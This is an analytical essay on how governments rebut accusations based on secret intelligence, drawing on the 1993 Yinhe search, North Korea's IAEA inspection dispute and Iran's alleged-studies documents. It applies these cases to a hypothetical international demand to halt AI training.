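Evidence from China supports the same conclusion. In *Harnessing the Masses*, Yue (2021) compared surveys from before and after each of two disputes, the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands and the US–China trade war of 2018–19. Anti-foreign feeling rose moderately, but general political support did not change.

### Why unseen evidence is easy to call fabricated

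A government has to explain evidence that everyone can see. If the sender publishes a photograph of an undeclared data centre, officials must say what the building is for, and a journalist or an inspector may catch them if they lie. If the sender publishes only its conclusion, officials can simply deny it, without giving any details that could be wrong. An innocent government would issue the same denial, so outsiders can't learn anything from it.

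The target government can also plausibly claim that the sender wants a commercial advantage. Unless the halt is reciprocal, the sender's companies would gain from it even if the evidence were perfect. North Korea answered its accusers in a similar way in 1993, when it announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Secrecy can protect both sides from correction. Radnitz observes that officials who base a claim on state secrets shield themselves from sceptics, and gives the example of Joseph McCarthy, the senator who asserted in 1950 that there were communists in the US State Department. Many people have learned to distrust such accusations, which is bad for a sender whose secret evidence is real. But the target government can also cite secret evidence, announcing that its intelligence services have discovered the real purpose of the halt but that it can't show the proof. Radnitz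 thinks such statements also remind people how much the authorities know. The public would be unable to check either government's claim and would probably believe whichever side it already trusted.

People at home who suspect that the halt is justified have no evidence to show. They are asking their fellow citizens to believe a foreign government over their own, and officials can easily call that disloyal.

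Releasing the evidence later may not repair the damage. The government can ask why the release took so long and suggest that the sender spent the time forging the evidence. The government risks more if it has already seen the evidence in private, because the sender could publish part of it and show that ministers had lied. A sender protecting an informant can hardly make that threat.

### Whether public anger binds the government

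A government that has spent weeks telling people that a halt is a foreign plot may find it awkward to comply. How awkward is disputed, and much of the best evidence comes from China.

The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that nationalist protests can constrain Chinese leaders even though they don't face elections, contrary to the common belief that the Communist Party can turn nationalism on and off at will (*Jessica Chen Weiss*, The Diplomat, 2014). For the book *Powerful Patriots*, Weiss studied dozens of anti-foreign protests between 1985 and 2012. The research took more than 14 months of fieldwork and over 170 interviews with activists, protesters, officials and analysts in China, Japan and the United States (National Committee on US–China Relations, 2014). It included protests that the government prevented. A study of only the protests that took place would miss the times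 when leaders chose to keep the public quiet.

*Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) argues that anti-foreign protests are dangerous to an authoritarian government because they are hard to put down and may turn against it. Leaders who allow them anyway make it harder for themselves to concede, and foreign governments can see this. Stopping the protests shows that leaders are willing to annoy their own nationalists for the sake of an agreement, and it leaves them more room to negotiate.

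Weiss compares two crises with the United States. Beijing allowed large protests in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. It prevented protests in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Weiss concludes that this difference did much to shape how foreign observers judged China's intentions.

The comparison is better evidence of what foreigners believed than of what Chinese leaders would have done without the crowds. The crises also differed in other ways. The bombing, for example, killed Chinese citizens inside their own embassy. In both cases the government seems to have had a choice at the beginning, though that choice isn't always made in the capital. Wallace and Weiss examined 377 anti-Japanese protests in 208 of China's 287 cities, and argue that their spread depended on how ready citizens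 were to mobilise and how much local officials feared instability.

Weiss's work suggests that a government that wants to comply with a halt should stop protests before they grow, and avoid promising that it will never stop training. A government that wants to refuse can let people march and then tell the sender that public anger prevents it from complying. An order about FLOP is much less likely to draw a large protest than the bombing of an embassy, so if a government tolerated a large protest against a halt, that would be a sign that it did not mean to comply.

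A government's own rhetoric may constrain it less than street protests do. Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. People disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. Approval also rose when the government presented restraint as a way to succeed later, or reminded people of past injustices by foreigners. A government could therefore denounce a halt in general terms, obey it, and say that the country was biding its time.

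### Whether television can change people's minds

Pan, Shao and Xu (2021), in *How government-controlled media shifts policy attitudes through framing*, give more reason to think that a government can persuade its public to accept a change of position. They examined whether Chinese state media can move people towards either side of an issue on which the government has changed its position, using the reform of state-owned companies and China's dispute with the Philippines in the South China Sea. In July 2016, for example, state television called an international ruling against China in that dispute completely invalid. A year later, it was reporting on dialogue and cooperation with the Philippines.

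With help from Chinese media professionals, Pan and colleagues made six two-minute news segments in the style of the country's main evening news. Three were about the Philippines. One was hawkish and described China's sovereignty as sacred and inviolable, one was dovish and covered trade and common prosperity, and one gave background facts without stating the government's position. The same academic appeared in all three so that differences between speakers couldn't affect the result.

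The 830 respondents, recruited online in 26 provinces, each watched one randomly chosen segment on each issue. They then chose between defending sovereignty (1), adapting to circumstances (2) and cooperating with the Philippines (3). Compared with the neutral segment, the dovish one moved the average answer about 0.15 points towards cooperation, and the hawkish one about 0.3 points towards defending sovereignty. On a broader index built from nine related questions, the shifts were closer in size, at 0.19 and 0.26 standard deviations. Nationalists and non-nationalists both moved towards the position of the segment they watched. Among the 353 people Pan and colleagues reached again after 48 hours, those who had seen the dovish segment still favoured cooperation more than those who had seen the hawkish one.

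This suggests that a government that wanted to comply with a halt might win over even some nationalists by talking about safety, or about the trade an agreement would protect, instead of sovereignty. Doing so probably wouldn't make the government more popular, since the segments had no detectable effect on patriotism or trust in the government.

But each participant saw only one position on the Philippines, from a source that most took to be state television, so nobody saw a reversal after a month of the opposite message. Pan and colleagues also think the effect depends on the government's ability to suppress rival accounts, which would be unusual in a democracy. Even in China, developers and officials who opposed the halt might offer a rival account. The respondents, whose average age was 31, were not a representative sample. Their average answer across all three segments was 1.57, which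 is closer to defending sovereignty than to cooperation.

These results are compatible with Weiss's argument, because Pan and colleagues measured small shifts in survey respondents' average opinion, while Weiss studied the minority who might protest. A government can persuade most of the country and still fear that minority. It would do best to choose its position before it has stirred anyone up.

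Time may help a government that wants to back down. Yue surveyed over 3,000 Chinese citizens in August 2018 and January 2019, while the trade war was escalating, and asked them to judge its possible outcomes. They approved more of standing firm if they thought it would improve China's reputation for resolve, and less if they expected economic losses. In August, concern about losses had at most a fifth as much influence as reputation. By January it had about half as much influence as reputation, and the two were nearly equal among people who viewed the United States more favourably.

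A halt might not follow that course. In the trade war, backing down could end the tariffs, so the economic argument favoured compromise. Obeying a halt would instead mean giving up whatever the next generation of models might have earned. The public would probably tire of defiance only if it brought penalties that people noticed. If the sender threatened none, the government would have less reason to comply and would find it harder to explain why it had.

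## What secrecy added in the 1993 accusations against China and North Korea

Two disputes from 1993 give some idea of how governments react to accusations based on intelligence the public can't see. The United States accused China of shipping ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and a search of the ship found none. The same year, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, used another country's satellite pictures to demand access to two sites in North Korea. The agency also had its own laboratory results. Both accused governments called the intelligence false, but both had other reasons to be angry, so it is hard to tell how much the secrecy mattered.

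### The accusation against the Yinhe

The Yinhe, a Chinese container ship with a crew of 28, left Dalian on 15 July 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (1993), American intelligence agencies had learned that Iran had ordered a large amount of chemicals from China that could be used to make poison gas, and they tracked and photographed the ship from the day it sailed.

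John Tkacik, then the chief China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, described the early stages in a 2001 interview, from which Simone van Heijst published excerpts. Officials thought the information was "solid gold", and it went straight to the White House. The CIA worried that China would get rid of the evidence if Washington shared what it knew, so American diplomats first asked the Chinese foreign ministry only whether selling the chemicals to Iran would be illegal under Chinese law. They waited until the ship had left Chinese ports before making the accusation.

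This protected the evidence but also meant that nobody could open the container on a Chinese dock. When the ship called at Singapore, customs officers found the suspect container listed in its papers but couldn't open its doors because the containers stood too close together. Tkacik was speaking from memory nearly eight years later, and some of his dates can't be right. For example, he put the ship in Jakarta in late August, but newspapers reported it near the Gulf of Oman by the middle of that month.

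American officials first tried privately to persuade China to turn the ship around. In early August China made the dispute public and accused the United States of bullying, and American officials then spoke with great confidence. One told the Los Angeles Times anonymously, "We know these chemicals are bound for Iran's chemical weapons plants", and put the amount at tens of tons. A Navy officer identified the chemicals as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of agents that blister the skin, and thionyl chloride, an ingredient of both blister and nerve agents. The Independent's *US cargo threat* reported that Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, claimed to have "reliable information" that chemical weapons were on board, although the charge was only about ingredients.

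These officials didn't show their evidence, so the public could judge only how sure they sounded. But they had named a ship, two chemicals and an approximate amount, which let others check the claim without learning where it came from.

It took weeks to arrange a check of the Yinhe's cargo. The United Arab Emirates, under American pressure, refused to let the ship unload at Dubai. Richards (1993) reported in *US thwarts 'suspicious' cargo ship* that American warships had not allowed it past the Strait of Hormuz, though the US government denied interfering with its progress. The ship spent more than three weeks in international waters and ran short of water and fuel. China insisted that the cargo for Iran was paper, metal goods and machine parts. The Independent reported that President Jiang Zemin had personally told members of the US Congress that the ship carried no banned chemicals, and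 that China had offered to allow a cargo check at Dubai.

Saudi Arabia eventually offered to act as a neutral third party. Chinese and Saudi officials searched the ship in the Saudi port of Dammam and consulted American experts. The Los Angeles Times' *No Weapons Chemicals Found on Gulf Ship, China Says* described this compromise as setting a precedent.

### An empty search

Tkacik recalled that the inspectors went straight to the suspect container and found toys and ballpoint pens. They then searched the other containers, about 600 in all, and found no chemicals there either. On 4 September the State Department admitted that no chemicals had been found, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. The department's spokesman, Mike McCurry, called the inconvenience to China and Saudi Arabia "unfortunate" but did not apologise. He said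 the original information had come from "a number of credible sources", which he did not identify.

In private, some officials still believed the intelligence and thought that somebody had unloaded the chemicals or dumped them at sea after the ship left China. The South China Morning Post commentary *Yinhe incident shows US in a bad light* ridiculed this idea, since the US Navy had supposedly kept the ship under close surveillance all the way. One American official replied that nobody can track a ship minute by minute. Tkacik also considered that China might have planted false information to embarrass the United States, or that a container might simply not have got to where it was supposed to be.

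These explanations put the blame in very different places. Outsiders couldn't choose between them without the original reports and the surveillance records, which were secret. If the United States could have published a freight order listing the chemicals, for example, people could at least have seen why Washington was suspicious. Secrecy probably didn't cause the mistake, but it left the United States unable to show that the mistake was honest.

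The next day, China's government demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. Washington agreed to neither. A front-page editorial in the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, accused the United States of using unfounded intelligence to pressure sovereign countries.

Beijing also used the empty search in a separate dispute. In late August the United States had imposed trade sanctions on China for allegedly exporting parts of M-11 missiles to Pakistan, again on the basis of intelligence. Chinese officials and journalists deliberately described the two accusations in the same language to suggest that if American intelligence was wrong about the ship, it could be wrong about the missiles too.

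Much of China's anger came from grievances that publishing the evidence would not have removed. Warships had followed a civilian ship for weeks, and the missile sanctions were new. The International Olympic Committee was also due to vote on 23 September on Beijing's bid for the 2000 Games, which had opponents in the US Congress. But publication might have made it harder to use the failed charge about the ship to discredit the one about the missiles. Both charges depended on the reputation of the same intelligence agencies, so one failure damaged both. If Washington had published separate proof about the missiles, the toys and pens in Dammam would have had no bearing on it.

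### How China has used the case since

The South China Morning Post reported that the Chinese magazine *Outlook* argued soon afterwards that the Yinhe was not an isolated incident and that some Americans were still obsessed with the Cold War. According to Tkacik, whenever Americans brought the Chinese intelligence about weapons exports, the Chinese cited the ship as a reason not to listen. Tkacik thought China's record on such exports in the early 1990s was poor, so the mistaken accusation may well have helped China dismiss some later ones that were true.

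Chinese state media have also presented the episode as a national humiliation. By their account, the United States cut off the ship's GPS signal, which gave China a reason to build its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou. But Jiang was conciliatory toward Washington after the search, even though hardliners and some military officers thought his response was weak. The resentment lasted for years but didn't cause a break between the two governments.

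A similar accusation was made in April 2026, after the United States seized a container ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Nikki Haley, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, wrote that the ship had been travelling from China to Iran and was used to carry chemicals for missiles. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that the ship sailed under a foreign flag and objected to any "malicious association" with it, according to Xinhua's *China opposes malicious association after US seizes ship in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). This is weak evidence that the Yinhe incident still influences Chinese officials, because they could have denied the charge without any precedent.

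The failure could also have made the United States more hesitant. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried that it would make everyone "super-cautious" about acting on intelligence in future. If a training halt turned out to be groundless, the target state could cite it in response to every later warning, and the sender might wait too long before giving one.

### North Korea's mismatched samples

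North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its agreement to let the IAEA inspect its nuclear material came into force only in April 1992. That May, North Korea gave the agency a list of this material, called the initial report, and inspectors began to check it.

Plutonium gradually builds up in uranium fuel inside a reactor. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, from the highly radioactive waste. The plutonium and the waste each contain a mix of isotopes, variants of an element with different weights. The mix depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match. North Korea had declared a small amount of plutonium and said it had all come from damaged fuel rods reprocessed in a single operation in 1990.

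Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and from July 1992 the analyses showed that the two didn't match. The mismatch pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared and waste that it had not shown the inspectors. The analyses also suggested several operations instead of one. In April 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and waste were like two gloves that don't match, so there should be two more gloves somewhere. He also acknowledged that errors in lists of declared nuclear material are common and usually get cleared up (IAEA, 1993). The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium came to grams or kilograms.

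The agency had collected this evidence itself, from material that North Korea had handed over. But the samples couldn't show where the rest of the plutonium was. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist and fairly easy to hide, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The agency therefore looked for the waste, using information from a third party, which North Korea identified as the United States.

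In September 1992 two officials from the agency visited two places at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. They became convinced that one had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the agency lost interest in it. The other was a building that held some military equipment and appeared to have one storey. Satellite pictures from different stages of its construction later showed a lower floor, hidden behind landscaping and apparently for nuclear waste. Pictures from that autumn showed another site at Nyongbyon with the layout of a waste store. Someone had removed the road, planted trees and shrubs, and was covering the site with earth.

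### Who saw the pictures

The agency first asked for an informal visit to both sites, which it thought North Korea would find easier to accept than a formal inspection. North Korea refused. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the country objected that the sites were military, not nuclear, and that the agency had used information from a third party. The agency's team replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's list, and that it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites.

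On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which can cover places a country has not declared. The agency had never requested one for an undeclared site. North Korea's agreement allowed special inspections if the information it provided was inadequate, so the mismatched samples were enough to justify one. The agency needed the satellite pictures mainly to know where to go.

The agency's Board of Governors, made up of representatives of member states, discussed the request from 22 to 25 February. It held a closed session because the agency's experts were going to present confidential material from the inspections, so the secrecy was partly for North Korea's benefit. The board heard a detailed account of the mismatch and saw the pictures. It then adopted a resolution without a vote, calling on North Korea to give access to both sites, and made the text available to all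 member states.

It isn't clear whether North Korea's delegates saw the pictures. The resolution mentions statements by North Korea's representative, so the country took some part in the meeting. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 20 April 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994) contains a memorandum in which North Korea's foreign ministry complained that Blix had shown the board slides of a "forged" satellite picture of a military site. The ministry therefore knew by then what the board had seen, but its delegates might not have been in the room and might have heard about the slides from someone else.

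North Korea's government already knew what was under its own building, so if its delegates didn't see the pictures, it lost only the chance to dispute particular details, such as the date of an image.

### Why North Korea said it was leaving the treaty

On 10 March North Korea's minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, told Blix that the country could not consider receiving inspectors for now. The United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a large joint military exercise, and North Korea's supreme commander had declared a "state of semi-war". On 12 March the government announced that it would withdraw from the treaty.

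North Korea began its statement, which the IAEA attached to its report, by calling Team Spirit a rehearsal for nuclear war. The government then complained that the agency was acting on "intelligence information" that the United States had fabricated. It argued that accepting the inspection would legitimise American spying and that the Americans would demand access to one military site after another. It also accused the agency of double standards because the inspectors would not examine American nuclear bases in South Korea. The government said it would change its position only when the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the agency became impartial again.

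The exercise clearly mattered, since it was the first complaint in the statement, and ending American threats was the first condition for staying in the treaty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have left. It had not accepted that the pictures were genuine, and its foreign ministry was still calling them forged ten months later. This would be hard to explain if secret intelligence had been its main reason for leaving.

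But the Team Spirit exercise can't explain the mismatched samples, or the earth that covered the waste site the previous autumn. North Korea had also been refusing access to the hidden floor since the winter, before the exercise began, though by January people already expected the exercise and tension was rising.

North Korea's wish to hide plutonium explains more. It failed to give the IAEA satisfactory explanations of the sample results or adequate supporting documents, though it could have done so without discussing the satellite pictures. In March 1994 it stopped inspectors from taking swabs in part of its reprocessing plant, which it had itself declared to the agency. Its foreign ministry said the agency would have used the swabs to make up more inconsistencies. In May it hastily removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented the agency from checking the fuel's history, according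 to an IAEA fact sheet. By early 2003 the agency had still not been able to verify the original list. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but the test doesn't show how much plutonium it had hidden by 1992.

North Korea's refusal to let inspectors in is fairly good evidence that it was hiding something, though not proof. A government can have innocent reasons for keeping inspectors out of a military site, especially one its enemy has chosen. But Blix offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, as long as the inspectors could still take samples, and the agency had cleared a site of suspicion by visiting it in September.

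### Objecting to the source

Because the United States had supplied the pictures, North Korea could argue about American motives and never had to explain in public why its waste did not match its plutonium. The agency had independent evidence, but that did not protect it. North Korea accused the agency of making up the inconsistencies too, and its officials of joining an American plot.

Publishing the pictures might not have helped much, because the objection was mainly to their source. They would still have come from spy satellites, and a government can call a published picture forged as easily as a secret one. But publication would have helped other people judge the charge, because independent experts could have compared the pictures with each other and looked for signs of tampering.

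North Korea objected to the agency sharing evidence as well as to its use of evidence from outside. In a letter of 16 March 1993, Choi accused Blix of internationalizing the matter by showing the supposed inconsistencies to other member states without North Korea's agreement. The 1994 memorandum accused agency officials of passing confidential information from the inspections to the United States. A target state that has already decided to reject a halt could probably object in either case too, complaining of secret evidence if the sender withholds it and of stolen secrets if the sender publishes it.

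North Korea had signed an agreement that allowed special inspections, but it refused the first one and said it had accepted the agreement only on condition that the United States stopped threatening it. A country that had joined a treaty limiting AI training could say something similar if an international body used evidence from a rival's intelligence services to lower the limit.

The agency had more success with other governments. The board supported Blix without a vote in February and again on 18 March, and on 1 April it found that North Korea had broken its agreement and referred the matter to the Security Council. These governments had seen the pictures and heard about laboratory results from an agency they belonged to. It is impossible to say whether the pictures or the laboratory results persuaded them, but such closed sessions could give third countries the evidence they would need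 before punishing a state for refusing a halt.

### Accepting a test

China and North Korea both angrily denied the charges and accused the United States of bullying or plotting, so their tone was a poor guide to who was right. How each responded to a possible test was a better guide. China offered to have the cargo checked and eventually let foreigners open the containers. North Korea refused to allow samples that could have exposed the pictures as forgeries if they were fake.

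Refusing an inspection would be weaker evidence of guilt in a dispute over an AI training halt than it would be for a cargo ship. Opening a container of toys reveals nothing of value, but a data centre may hold a company's most valuable models or run military software, so even an innocent government might refuse to let a rival's inspectors inside.

Some accusations would also be impossible to test in this way. If the sender claims that a particular building is being used for forbidden training, inspectors can go there even if the sender never reveals how it found out. If the sender claims that AI in general has become able to help a novice make a pathogen, there is no site to inspect. The target state could run its own tests, but a negative result might only mean that it had used the wrong test or a weaker model. Its government could deny the finding for years, and no search like the one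 that embarrassed the United States in 1993 could settle the dispute.

The two cases also provide little evidence about how ordinary people react. Both governments largely controlled what their citizens heard, and nobody seems to have polled either public about the accusations. The cases are better evidence of how officials use secrecy in an argument. Even there, the North Korean case is unusually favourable to the accuser, because the agency had physical samples before it showed anyone a picture. In Iran, it later had to rely much more on documents from other governments.

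## What secrecy added in the dispute over Iran's nuclear documents

In 2005 the IAEA learned of a large collection of papers that seemed to show Iran working on a nuclear warhead. Another government had supplied the papers and limited what the agency could show Iran. Iran said they were forgeries. More of the evidence became public in an agency report in 2011 and in an archive that Israel displayed in 2018. This dispute is therefore a better test of the effect of secrecy than the accusations of 1993, because a forecaster can check whether Iran resisted less after more of the evidence was public.

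### What the documents described

The agency called the collection the "alleged studies" and later described it as more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings (IAEA, 2011). The documents described three projects. One was to make "green salt", a uranium compound that a plant can turn into pure metal or into material for enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in reactors and, at higher levels, in bombs. Another involved high explosives and detonators that fire almost simultaneously. The last redesigned the nose of Iran's Shahab 3 missile to hold a new payload.

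Detonators like these have a few civilian uses, and a missile can carry conventional explosives, so the charge depended heavily on a link between the uranium and the missile. When Iran sent its main reply in May 2008, the agency could not yet show Iran such a link. The agency saw documents connecting the two projects only later.

The agency did not name the government that supplied the papers. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said all but one came from the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear questions on Iran unresolved*, someone had supposedly smuggled them out of Iran on a laptop.

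Inspectors already had good reason to distrust Iran. In 2003 and 2004 they confirmed that it had experimented for years with undeclared nuclear material at undeclared sites.

### What Iran saw in 2008

The IAEA (2009) says it shares intelligence from member states with the accused country only after vetting it, and only if the government that supplied it agrees. The agency admits that it has limited means of checking such intelligence independently, so it compares the information with what it knows from other sources.

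In August 2007 Iran and the agency agreed on a plan to settle their disputes, and within six months they had dealt with everything except the alleged studies and some related questions. The agency showed Iran some of the documents on 3–5 February 2008. It did not get permission to show more until 15 February, according to a report reproduced in MCIS CNS's *NPT Briefing Book 2010* (2010), a collection of documents on nuclear diplomacy. The report, dated a week later on 22 February, notes that Iran had not responded.

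Soltanieh gave Iran's version to the agency's board that June, in a speech summarised in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations* (2008). He said Iran had seen 86 pages, all on a screen, and that its experts had spent three days taking notes. The agency gave Iran a list of the documents but not the documents themselves, because the United States would not allow copies. If the collection was already a thousand pages long, Iran had seen less than a tenth of it. But Soltanieh also said the agency's head of safeguards had told Iran it was seeing all the documents on the subject.

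He argued that the pages were obvious fakes because the letters did not follow the defence ministry's format, nothing carried a secrecy marking, and only some Persian words connected the papers to Iran. He said Iran could easily prove the forgery if it had the originals.

Some of this was reasonable, because nobody can examine a file properly from a slide. A government accused on the basis of a fake would badly need a copy, though a guilty one would be just as keen to avoid discussing the file. But Iran could have produced genuine ministry letters for comparison. ElBaradei, then head of the agency, also told its board in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* (2008) that Iran had conceded that some of the names of people, places and organisations were correct. This didn't prove that the documents were genuine, since a careful forger would use real names, but it did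 give Iran something it could explain.

### Whether Iran had seen enough to answer

The agency partly agreed with Iran's complaint in its August 2009 report. It said that the suppliers' limits on sharing were making detailed discussions with Iran more difficult, but that Iran had already seen enough to give a substantive answer.

Both statements can be true, because they concern different ways of answering. Iran needed copies, preferably the original files, to show that the documents were fake, but it needed only the names to explain what the people and workshops named in them had really been doing. The agency asked to meet these people and visit these places, partly to test the claim of forgery. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), issued that November, reports that the agency was still waiting for a reply.

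Iran may also have had ordinary military secrets to protect. In talks with the agency in 2015, it refused to discuss some of its explosives modelling because the work had a strong conventional military aspect.

The agency had several reasons for taking the documents seriously. They were technically complex and consistent with one another, and they included routine correspondence of the sort a real programme produces. Inspectors met the government that supplied the files several times to ask where they came from and how it had tested them. More than ten other governments gave the agency information on purchases, travel and finances that tended to support the documents. People the agency interviewed, including a leading figure in the smuggling network that had sold nuclear technology to Iran, also gave information that tended to support them.

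The agency called these sources independent. That may overstate their independence, because intelligence services exchange information, and ten governments could be repeating what they had heard from two or three. The evidence was also uneven. Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011) noted that the sourcing was thin for alleged work after 2003. For example, a single unnamed government had reported that Iran tried after 2004 to make parts of a neutron initiator, the device that starts the chain reaction in a bomb.

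In September 2009, *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* (ElBaradei, 2009) called on Iran to give inspectors access to people, information and places, and on the suppliers of the documents to let the agency share as much as possible. By then some member states were telling reporters that the agency was hiding evidence against Iran from its own board. ElBaradei called the accusation "politically motivated and totally baseless". An international body that handles other countries' secrets can evidently lose the trust of the countries that make accusations as well as the country they accuse.

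Two weeks later Iran told the agency that it was building another enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. It said it had started work there in 2007 because of threats to bomb its main plant at Natanz. Satellite pictures showed construction between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several governments had given the agency detailed information about the plant's design, and inspectors found in October that this information was accurate. The episode showed that secret intelligence about Iran could be right and that Iran was still telling inspectors about its facilities late, though it didn't authenticate the laptop files.

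### How other governments reacted

Iran's most reliable defenders at the agency were in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that formed outside the Cold War alliances. Their support began before the secrecy. In September 2003, two years before the alleged studies reached the agency, the Non-Aligned Movement (2003) objected to a draft resolution because it demanded more of Iran than the treaty required and set a deadline.

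The movement's ministers met in Tehran in July 2008. According to Critical Threats' *NAM-Iran Relations* (2009), they defended every country's right to peaceful nuclear technology and welcomed Iran's cooperation with the agency. The movement repeated much of this to the board in September. *NAM backs Iran's peaceful nuclear activities* (2008), by Iran's state news agency IRNA, reported the statement without mentioning the withheld documents. That omission is odd if their being withheld had won Iran the support, since Soltanieh was complaining about them to reporters that same week.

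The documents were more prominent at the June 2009 board meeting, which American diplomats described in a confidential cable that later leaked, US Mission UNVIE Vienna's *IAEA/IRAN* (2009). The movement's joint statement called on governments to give Iran copies of the alleged studies and treated Iran's lack of copies as an obstacle to inspection. It did not mention Iran's own failure to cooperate. Cuba and Venezuela spoke of documents of "doubtful origin", and Malaysia and Egypt also questioned the credibility of the accusations.

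The American diplomats were not neutral and dismissed the movement as Iran's mouthpiece, but some of what they reported was inconvenient for Washington. South Africa wanted Iran to answer the questions and other governments to provide the documents. Argentina, in a statement otherwise very critical of Iran, asked for new ways of sharing the documents with it. Mexico and Switzerland also raised the issue of the documents, and Turkey suggested that their suppliers could help.

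Withholding the documents therefore won Iran some sympathy, including from countries that were not its allies, but only on a narrow point. Most of the board still told Iran to cooperate. A few governments may not have meant what they said in public. Egypt, for example, had privately told the American ambassador that it was worried about Iran, then left this out of its speech.

The secrecy did not protect Iran from punishment either. The UN Security Council passed six resolutions on its nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. These also dealt with uranium enrichment, which Iran was doing openly, so governments could support them without believing the alleged studies. Whoever imposes a training halt may have no such visible violation to point to, so third countries would have to rely much more on evidence they couldn't see.

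### What publication changed

In November 2011 the agency's new head, Yukiya Amano, set out the evidence in a long annex to his report. Iran's state news agency, IRNA, called the evidence unfounded in *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims* (2011), while it was still predicting what the annex would contain. Iran and the nuclear agency then held ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 without making progress.

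The annex summarised the documents without reproducing them and did not name most of those who supplied them. Anyone could still read what Iran was accused of doing, including the names of projects and organisations. Iran's position did not change.

Iran became more cooperative when it had something to gain. In November 2013, while negotiating with six powers over its nuclear programme, it agreed to a new series of steps with the agency. By May 2014 it was discussing its detonators with inspectors, the first substantive talks on such questions in more than five years. Iran and the agency signed a plan to settle the remaining questions on 14 July 2015, the day Iran concluded the agreement that would lift most international sanctions. Iran delivered written explanations a month later. In its account of these talks, the agency did not mention Iran receiving the original documents first.

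An earlier episode shows how exposure can influence a government. In 2002 information about Iran's secret sites at Natanz and Arak became public. By late 2003 Iran had promised full disclosure and accepted wider inspections. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had also halted its weapons programme that autumn, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure. But the United States had invaded neighbouring Iraq that spring, and other governments told the International Atomic Energy Agency that fear about the situation in Iraq had led to the halt. Inspectors could also visit Natanz and Arak, which made the evidence harder for Iran to dismiss as forged than a document would have been.

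Secrecy probably caused only a small part of Iran's resistance. It delayed discussion in early 2008 and made it impossible to challenge the documents properly. It was more useful to Iran as an excuse. The excuse was a good one because the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency himself kept asking those who had supplied the documents to share more. Iran would most likely have found another reason not to discuss the documents even if it had received every page.

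The IAEA's investigation supports this. In its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), the agency said that Iran had confirmed much of the information about its organisations but still denied that they were part of a weapons programme. Inspectors visited two workshops described in the missile documents and found that they matched. At Parchin, a military complex where Iran had allegedly installed a chamber for testing explosives, satellite pictures showed Iran demolishing buildings and scraping the ground after the agency asked for access in 2012. Iran said that the main building had always been used to store chemicals for explosives, but samples taken there did not support this.

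The agency concluded that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and some computer modelling of one as late as 2009.

Some of the intelligence held up less well. The design for making green salt was flawed and worse than what Iran already had in its declared programme. This is a little strange if the project was real, though a small team working in isolation might have produced such a design. The agency also decided that one sign of work on a neutron source was weaker than it had thought. In 2011 it had said that a large explosives experiment took place in the region of Marivan, but it later came to believe that "Marivan" was the name of a test site. Inspectors who searched the region would have found nothing, and Iran could have used the failed search much as China used the search of the Yinhe.

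The board closed the matter in December 2015. *IAEA Releases Report on PMD in Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Iranian news agency Tasnim, opened by saying that inspectors had no credible indications of suspicious work. The inspectors had actually reported no credible indications of weapons work after 2009.

### The archive from Tehran

In April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli agents had taken a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. They took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on discs. Israel gave full copies to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United States, Britain and France.

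Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019) report in *The Iran Nuclear Archive* that they examined some of the material during a briefing by Israeli intelligence. They had no authentication experts or Persian speakers with them, and couldn't tell whether the rest of the archive held anything in Iran's favour. But they found the case for the archive's authenticity convincing because the material was detailed and fitted what was already known. If the archive is genuine, it shows that Iran planned to build five nuclear weapons and test one underground, had got further than the International Atomic Energy Agency thought in 2015, and continued part of the work after the 2003 halt, some secretly and some under civilian cover.

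This evidence strongly supports the general accusation of 2005, though it doesn't prove that every page on the laptop was genuine. It also came from Israel, which Iran trusts no more than it trusts the United States.

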